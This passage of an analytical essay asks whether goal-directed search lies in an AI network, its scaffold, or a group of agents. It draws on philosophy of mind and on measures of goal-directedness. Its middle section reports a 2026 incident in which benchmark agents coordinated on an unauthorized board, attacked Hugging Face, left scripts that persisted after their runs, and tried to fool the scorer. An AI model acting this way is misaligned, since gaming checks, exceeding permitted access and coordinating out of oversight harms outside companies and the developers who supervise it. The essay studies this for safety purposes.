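But text is easier to read than activations, and a second model can also continue a half-finished written plan, as models did in the goal-drift experiments when they took over another agent's record. Activations from the Sokoban network would usually be useless to a separately trained network. People and software can also insert a line, correct a mistake or delete the plan, and the next pass will work from the changed text. The plan therefore isn't tied to the network that wrote it, although the skill of continuing it is in whichever network reads it.

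Outcome training also doesn't move the search into a single pass. He and colleagues trained some of their small networks further by rewarding only the final answer. On lists of 32 moves, these networks scored between 71% and 80% with their text and fell to chance without it. Rewarding success over a whole run had selected for writing useful text, not for solving the task without it. If the trained network is defined as what the weights compute in one pass, a result like this is no evidence of an internal optimizer.

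However, a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its activations had combined a rough total with a memorized rule for the last digit. Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, the text can leave out part of the computation that produced each step.

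An internal optimizer also needs an objective, and outcome training may or may not build one into the network. Goals that vary between tasks can come from the prompt. But in every task, a checker decides whether the run succeeded, so training might build the goal of passing the check into a reasoning model's procedure, as it did with the unchanging part of the Sokoban network's goal. Christiano expected training on reward to produce this kind of goal. Success alone can't distinguish such a model from one that does what the prompt says, because the two behave alike whenever the checker rewards what the prompt asks for.

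Outcome training therefore supports part of the inference. If a reasoning model solves a long, new problem without an outside planner, we can reasonably conclude that its weights contain a general procedure for searching in text, and that the model and its text together are an optimizer. This doesn't show that the search happens within a single pass, or that the weights contain a lasting objective of their own.

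The limit on depth offers some protection if they do. A standard transformer with an unwanted goal would find it hard to work out a long plan for that goal without leaving traces in its text. But some goals need little planning. For example, a network can act on a slight preference for one supplier in a single pass each time it names a part. Over a repair with 50 parts, that supplier could receive most of the orders without the network ever planning for it.

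## The July 2026 agent group that planned through a shared message board

In July 2026, many copies of one network, each with a separate task, began to plan together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had started tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

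In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI published a technical report the same day, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

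### From separate tests to a common project

Each agent's task came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tests. The prompt contained instructions to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, by using a specific weakness in a named program. According to the prompt, any other method would fail. But some tests were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag.

According to OpenAI, 198 of the tests had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tests that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved test was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

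The agents soon found a way to work out their flags without using the named weaknesses. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include.

The projects that Wijk and colleagues describe form a chain that runs backwards from a pass:

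1. To pass an impossible test, an agent has to make the scorer believe that it obtained the flag properly.
2. To do that, the agents have to tamper with the target program, the transcript or the grading.
3. To find a method that works, they need to know how the scorer operates.
4. Records of earlier runs might reveal this, and Hugging Face might hold such records.

An agent could help with one link without working out the others. Many agents that joined the attack had no clear account of how it would help them and were only looking for something useful to post.

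The board also preserved work when an agent's run ended. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same test and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

The group could learn things that no single agent could. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so the agent never observes its own scoring. Some agents left behind scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had stopped. One script sent the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this information in their own attempts.

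### One agent, the group or the weights

About 95% of the agents in the attack shared the weights of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers to the four questions depend on whether the boundary goes around one agent, all the agents and their board, or the weights that the copies share.

| Question | One agent | Agents with their board | Shared weights |
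|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the system store the goal? | In its prompt, its reasoning and the messages it has read | In assignments and project notes, and in the agents' own records | Not as text; possibly as tendencies to seek a pass and to help other agents |
| Where does the search run? | In its chain of thought and its own trials | Across many agents that try different routes and post the results | Nowhere until a copy runs |
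| What persists between steps? | Its record, until the run ends | The messages and files, even after their writers stop | The weights, which stay the same during the tests |
| What did training select? | Weights that succeed at many tasks, sometimes by cheating | Nobody deliberately trained this group, but the main model's training overlapped with an earlier unauthorized board | The same weights as in the single agent |

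It is difficult to tell whether the agents got their shared aim from the message board or from training, because copies of a network can act alike without communicating. If the aim came from training, finding it in 700 agents provides little more evidence about their weights than finding it in a few, because copies are not independent samples.

Understanding the messages may also have depended on weights that writers and readers shared. The board's first message was a short string of abbreviations asking for help, with almost no context. Agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators found many messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcripts. So the board, unlike the village notebook, may have held only part of the plan, and each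 reader's weights may have supplied the rest.

### Which aims the agents brought and which they picked up

The prompt instructed the agents to retrieve a flag by a permitted method. It didn't call for the attack, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

Many copies with impossible tests were already looking for ways to cheat when they noticed signs of other agents, before they read the main board. An agent had a similar idea during training in May. OpenAI reports that the agent needed a missing file and searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there.

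However, the decision to attack Hugging Face spread mainly through the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent confirmed another's early success.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

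| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of these agents joined without being ordered to. But all of them had read the board, and an agent that repeatedly reads about the need to understand the scorer may adopt this as its own aim without an order.

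OpenAI counts "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued.

### A plan that belonged to the group

On one interpretation, the group backchained from a pass without any single run needing to hold the whole plan. This fits the system reading of the backchaining argument, because the outcome and the search were in the agents' messages and many separate attempts, as they were in the notebook loop's page and program.

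The scripts that reported on the scorer are good evidence for this interpretation, because they let the group learn something that an isolated agent could not. The handed-over notes and assignments also support it, as do the agents that declined to join. Some wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and left it alone, although most agents on the board had the same weights and took part. So those weights didn't produce the aim in every copy.

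OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and system prompt. If so, the software and prompt strongly affect whether the model behaves this way, but they might be suppressing a tendency that the weights still contain.

The group was poorly organized. Agents duplicated one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied. The agent that sent hundreds of assignments also held a large part of the plan in its own run. It had worked out two objectives, to make a flag look legitimate and to hide how agents had first obtained it, and was pursuing several approaches to them. The group interpretation allows for this, since it requires only that the work didn't depend on any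 one agent knowing everything.

The board also couldn't continue the plan by itself. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, although the messages remained on the board. The attack had produced no useful information about the scorer, which may also explain some of the decline.

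### A tendency in the weights

The other interpretation is that copies shared an aim because their weights already contained a tendency towards it. The clearest evidence for this is accidental. On 6 July, while responding to a security problem, OpenAI replaced the software that held an earlier message board, which erased the messages. Tests resumed the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents had created two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that created the later one didn't know about the other. Erasing the messages had therefore not removed the habit of making boards.

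Training could have produced this habit. OpenAI trained the main model while agents were already using an unauthorized board. In a later review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding software became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Unauthorized communication remained about equally common overall, but its more serious forms increased sharply. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour, as outcome-based training can when cheating succeeds. OpenAI believes the communication began when agents generalized from tasks in which it had deliberately trained them to work together.

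This makes part of the network reading plausible again. On ordinary tasks, a model that aims to pass the check behaves like one that aims to follow its prompt, but here the two aims required different actions. The prompt permitted only one method, and many agents recognized that they were breaking its rules but kept trying to pass. Their behavior fits Christiano's expectation about training on reward.

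But the prompt included a statement that other methods would fail, so an agent could have got the aim of passing from the prompt. The agents' tendency to cheat mainly on unsolved tests is also inconclusive, because it would appear both in a network that aims to pass by any means and in one that just tries stranger things when it is stuck.

The weights may also contain several tendencies rather than one fixed objective. The agent that first proposed leaving scripts to report on the scorer removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its test outweighed the benefit. Another agent had a very large budget left, but others persuaded it to give up its run for an experiment. It reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. An objective of passing its own test explains why it had little to lose, but to explain why it helped, it would also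 need some tendency to help other agents or comply with their requests.

Even if the agents shared an aim, that alone would not make the network an internal optimizer under the 2019 definition. The agents wrote out much of their planning in their chains of thought and on the board. None of the reports examined the network's activations, so they don't show whether the network also searched within a forward pass, using an objective represented in those activations.

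### Copies that never read the board

Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the aim came from the weights. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all of which OpenAI had selected by searching for use of the board. They couldn't run new tests on the main model, and their investigation did not cover its training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

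The most useful comparison would be between agents that used the board and copies that never read it. Tens of thousands of agents ran, so there should be many such copies. Researchers would need to match the two groups on the same tests and similar budgets, because agents with impossible tests and more reasoning time were more likely to use the board. If 60% of the matched copies also tried to fool the scorer, the board would not be needed to explain that aim in most agents. If only 2% did, the messages would probably explain much of it.

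This comparison could still be biased, because the agents that found the board may have been the ones that searched hardest. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning copies to an empty board, one full of plans to fool the scorer, or one with a notice that the test is broken and a request to report it. If copies with the last board report the problem and stop, their aim comes from the messages, much as in the retargeting test. If they keep looking for ways to pass, it comes from something else.

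That could be the weights or the prompt, since every copy receives similar instructions. To tell which, some copies would need prompts that don't mention passing or failing. Giving the same boards to another developer's network would also help show whether the behaviour requires these weights.

Only OpenAI could run these experiments on the main model, and it says it has deactivated and encrypted the weights and restricted researchers' access to them. METR argues for outside investigations that would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

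## Tests for where a system ends

In every case so far, moving the boundary changed where the goal was stored and where the search ran. If people can draw that boundary wherever they like, the system reading and the network reading are equally correct descriptions of the same machine. Philosophers were arguing about a similar boundary, between a person's mind and the things the person uses, long before language models existed. More recently, AI researchers have proposed experiments for finding agents and measures of how strongly those agents pursue goals.

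### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, although nothing inside his head would have been different.

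Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of working out the answer.

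For Clark and Chalmers, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind only if it is there whenever he needs it, he can find things in it easily, and he routinely uses it and trusts what it says. They also consider requiring that he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

By the main conditions, the village notebook is part of the loop, because the program reads it before every question and uses its contents without checking them. But the village notebook supplies a desire as well as beliefs, whereas Otto's notebook supplied only a belief and his desire to see the exhibition was in his head. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes a similar difference in language-model agents, where outside software can take over memory and action selection, two functions that people usually consider central to thinking.

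One objection is that the real mind is whatever a person can take anywhere, and that a notebook is too easy to lose. Clark and Chalmers agree that this portable package is interesting in its own right. But they think reliable access is what matters, and point out that brains also temporarily lose some abilities during sleep or drunkenness.

### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They object that a thing can interact closely with a thinker without thinking or becoming part of the thinker's mind. Philosophers call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. According to Clark (2006), Adams and Aizawa regard the pencil as an especially bad example of an error common among defenders of the extended mind.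 In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa (2012) says most people now accept that the simplest arguments of this kind fail, but underestimate how often they still appear.

One reply is that the pencil itself doesn't have to think. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of something that does. Another reply is that even if close interaction doesn't make the notebook part of Otto's mind, something else might, so the fallacy alone can't show that the mind ends at the skull. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend into the world but deny that this actually happens. Their other main criticism is that defenders of the extended mind have no "mark of the cognitive", a standard for telling which processes count as thinking.

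That criticism has less force against the notebook loop, because the backchaining argument is about a specific process, a search that works backwards from a represented outcome. We can check which parts carry out the search without deciding whether any of them think. The program, the component and the page all contribute to it, but the table under the notebook doesn't, even though the notebook would fall without it.

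Shapiro's (2009) *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition* highlights Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition. A system that thinks can have parts that don't think. The distinction therefore also counts against inferring that a trained network contains an optimizer because the whole AI system plans. Adams and Aizawa deny that contact with a thinker makes a pencil think. By the same reasoning, contact with a page that states a goal doesn't give the network that goal.

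### A firm whose directors disagree with it

In a firm, unlike the notebook loop, every member is plainly an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that an organized group can be made up of agents and also be an agent itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give an example of how much a group can differ from its members, adapted here to a firm that makes pumps. The firm's three directors agree that they should launch a new pump if, and only if, people will buy it and the factory can build it.

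| | Will people buy it? | Can the factory build it? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. If the directors vote on the launch itself, the firm drops the pump. If they vote on the two questions and follow the agreed rule, the firm launches it against the wishes of two of the three. If each director answered both questions by coin toss, this conflict would occur in six of the 64 equally likely sets of answers. List and Pettit proved more generally that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent views, treats all members alike, and decides every proposition in the same way from the members' views on that proposition alone.

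The gap can be even wider. Suppose the launch also requires a safety certificate, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the firm launches the pump even though all three directors voted against it. No director individually reached the decision that the firm made.

This is another counterexample to the bridging premise, since the firm has a position that none of its members holds. But it doesn't show that the members have no goals. Each director may want a bonus or an easy year, and may have voted accordingly. If the firm changed its stated aim from profit to clean water for poor villages, its decisions would change, but a director who wanted a bonus would still want one. The critic who mentioned firms in the online debate was right that members need not share the long-run goal of the whole, but they bring other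 goals. The notebook component has no goal because we imagined it that way. A real network might resemble the component or a director, and finding that the whole system's goal is outside the network doesn't show which.

### Agents that adapt when their actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

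In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares and can go left or right. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

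The full procedure makes three kinds of change, always in a way that lets the system learn about them:

1. The experimenter changes one fact about how the world works, holds the rest fixed, and sees whose policies change.
2. The experimenter removes all the effects of a system's choice. If the system was adapting for the sake of those effects, it should now stop.
3. The experimenter removes the later effects of something the system responds to. The mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. It cares about the ice only as a means, but about the cheese for its own sake.

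Suppose the village's water changes and starts to ruin leather seals. When the program queries the notebook component for what must come immediately before "the pump runs", the component still returns a new leather seal, because its weights are frozen. It hasn't adapted, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about an ordinary thermostat, and about most policies learned by reinforcement learning once training has ended.

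A language model is harder to classify, because people can tell it that the facts have changed. If the program writes "the water here ruins leather" above its question, a capable model will probably name a rubber seal instead. The second kind of change then becomes useful. If the program adds that nobody will act on the answer, a component that only answers questions will still name the rubber seal, because its answer depends on the facts and not on the answer's effects. A component with the goal of enriching one supplier would have no reason to keep adapting its answers when they could not earn the supplier any money. But the experiment could miss a cruder bias. Frozen weights that bias answers towards the supplier in every situation would do so even when it earned the supplier nothing, so the component would seem no more of an agent than the rock.

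The whole loop adapts only if it gets feedback on whether its repairs worked. In the simplest version, the program detects that the pump has a new leather seal, marks that branch of the plan complete, and does nothing more even though the pump is still dry. If the program also records in a notebook which repairs have worked, it will stop ordering leather after a few failures. The loop then counts as an agent, but the network's weights stay the same because all the adaptation takes place in the notebook.

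At least one real system adapts in this way. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that works out the hidden rules of business software by editing a record and looking for changes it didn't make. It adds, refines or retires rules in an external list, while the language model stays the same. Later, the agent answers questions from the finished list and can no longer experiment. It could pass Kenton and colleagues' test during discovery, but it would not adapt to a new rule once the list is final, so the same software may be an agent only during discovery.

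The training process passes this test more easily. If leather seals stop working and the developers retrain the component on the new facts, its answers change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a learned policy together with its training as an agent, and they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. Like Garrabrant's widening to causal history, this approach still identifies an agent, but the agent is not the finished network alone. It also identifies what training adapts the weights for, though the network may have learned something else.

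### When two diagrams of one system are both right

The procedure can also give more than one correct answer for the same machine. In a common reinforcement learning design, a part called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents here. The actor's only objective is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's only objective is an estimate that matches the reward. Neither part has high reward as its objective. But a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's advice shows a single agent that does, and Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate.

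A third diagram wrongly treats the actor as a fixed mechanism instead of an agent, which suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. So the boundary can be drawn in more than one way, but a bad choice leads to false predictions.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the diagram includes. For example, if a diagram of the village leaves out "people have clean water", then "the pump runs" looks like the final goal rather than a means to clean water. The procedure also merges a human and a robot that want the same thing into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake. It could likewise merge three directors into their firm if they wanted only the firm's profit.

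### Scoring how goal-directed something is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticize the 2022 method because whether it finds an agent in a causal model can depend on whether someone has labeled certain variables as "mechanisms". The method's designers don't fully define how mechanisms, such as the mouse's decision rule, differ from ordinary variables. MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

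For a single choice between n actions, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(action | situation)] − log(1/n)

Here π_β is the predicted behavior of an agent that pursues the goal imperfectly. It gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is how well the action is expected to serve the goal. A higher β means the agent is predicted to pursue the goal more consistently. E is the average over what the system actually does.

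Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Guessing evenly between the two directions gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

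The score depends on what counts as a decision. If we record a mechanic's work as a choice between repairing the pump and leaving it, a mechanic who always does the right thing scores at most log 2, or 0.69. If we instead record it as a choice among ten repairs, only one of which works, the same mechanic scores log 10, or 2.30. Scores also add up over separate decisions, so a component that picks one of two suppliers 60% of the time scores 0.02 for one order but about 1.0 for 50. An investigator who treated the whole repair as one decision could easily miss that preference.

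The choice of possible goals matters just as much. Suppose the notebook's top line names a pump or a roof equally often, and the loop always buys seals for pumps and tiles for roofs. If we consider only goals about which item the loop buys, it scores 0, since it buys each half the time. If the goals can also depend on the top line, "buy what the job on the top line requires" predicts every purchase, and the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting goals depend on the instruction for systems like this. Comparing the two scores gives a numerical version of the retargeting test. A component that always picked the same one of two suppliers would score 0.69 even if the goals left out the instruction, because its preference doesn't depend on the instruction.

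In the extreme case where a system's own output is treated as its goal, any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would show little.

A high score also doesn't necessarily identify the goal the designers chose. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area. As MacDermott and colleagues enlarged this area from one square in each direction to four, the agent's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Its score for the best-fitting goal they could find stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so a goal covering only that part predicted its route better than the official goal did. The enlarged area was also easier to reach by accident,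 so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

The method requires running many policies in the environment, and its scores may not hold in new situations. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply it to a network's internal activations, which would bring the measurement closer to testing whether the network itself contains an optimizer.

### Is the boundary a fact or a choice?

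The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has goals when that helps us predict what it does, an approach he called the intentional stance. Both the 2022 experiment and the 2024 score build on his work. On Dennett's view, we could treat the component, the loop or the whole village as an agent, and more than one of these descriptions could be right.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a particular model fits a system. Watching a mouse run to some cheese doesn't settle whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Examining the mouse's internal workings may not settle it either, because the mouse could find cheese by searching for something yellow, and its goal would then depend partly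 on its surroundings. They also argue that when several agents respond to one another, calculating each one's goal quickly becomes impractical, which would affect any attempt to score a firm or a group of AI agents.

To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that similar goals need not produce an obvious pattern in the weights, but it is weak evidence about larger networks because the tasks were artificial and the classifiers read only raw weights. In the Sokoban networks, activations revealed much more than weights did.

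Other recent work also draws the boundary to suit its purpose. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), on AI systems for cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with its context and tools, and treats the goal as one of the inputs that determine its actions. That suits engineers who want to build something that makes discoveries. Chai and Railton prefer a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, each a matter of degree. They say people still set most goals for current AI systems, which are free mainly to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. The notebook loop would have a similar profile, with some planning and little autonomy, and its component would have even less of both.

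People choose whether to examine the component or the loop, but experiments determine whether the chosen system adapts and what it adapts for, so the boundary isn't a matter of taste. Those who believe that causal facts fix the boundary are right about the results, but the results don't tell us which system to examine, as those who follow Dennett hold.

### Letting the question fix the boundary

Which system we should examine can depend on what we want to predict. If the council wants to know what its loop will order next month, it needs to study the whole loop, including the top line, the program's rules, the record of past repairs and the component. Studying only the network would leave out much of what determines the orders. The software around real models also matters, as OpenAI found when it ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

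Suppose instead that the council lends the component to another village, which puts it in a loop for repairing roofs. The component keeps its general knowledge and any preference for a supplier in its weights, but the page about the pump stays behind. To predict what will survive the move, the council has to study the network. The network is the portable package that Clark and Chalmers thought worth studying in its own right, although they denied that it was the whole mind.

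The same rule applies to the firm. To predict whether it will launch the pump, we need to know its voting procedure as well as the directors' views. If Director B joins another company, we need to know about that director to predict what they will do there.

Other questions call for other boundaries:

| What we want to predict | What to examine | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| How the deployed system will behave | The network with its scaffold, notes and tools | The stated goal, or the obstacles |
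| What a network will bring to a new scaffold | The network | The scaffold, with the weights fixed |
| What a new network will take over from old notes | The notes and the new network | The notes, with the new network fixed |
| What further training will produce | The network with its training process | What training rewards |

The rule is hard to apply to the network because a language model can't be observed acting without some prompt and some software. A tester therefore has to try several scaffolds and see what stays the same. Suppose component A sends 90% of its orders to one supplier in the pump loop and 88% in the roof loop, while component B sends 50% and 52%. The preference evidently comes with component A. But if A's share were 90% in the pump loop and 50% in the roof loop, neither A nor the pump loop would explain the preference alone. The weights would hold a tendency that appears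 only in certain surroundings, so predicting what A will do after a move would require knowing which loop it was moving to.

Tests in a single scaffold can also make a network look weaker than it is. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that poor software can hide a model's abilities, so a small repair can suddenly make the system much more capable. Software might also hide unwanted tendencies, so good behaviour in one product is weak evidence about the weights.

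A developer could also abuse the rule by asking only the convenient question, such as whether a finished product follows its instructions, and never asking what the network would do elsewhere. This may be reasonable if the network will only run inside that product. But developers often use the same weights in many products and let customers build their own software around them, and anyone who steals the weights can do the same. People then need to know what the network itself contributes to each system, and they can't learn that from seeing one product follow harmless instructions.
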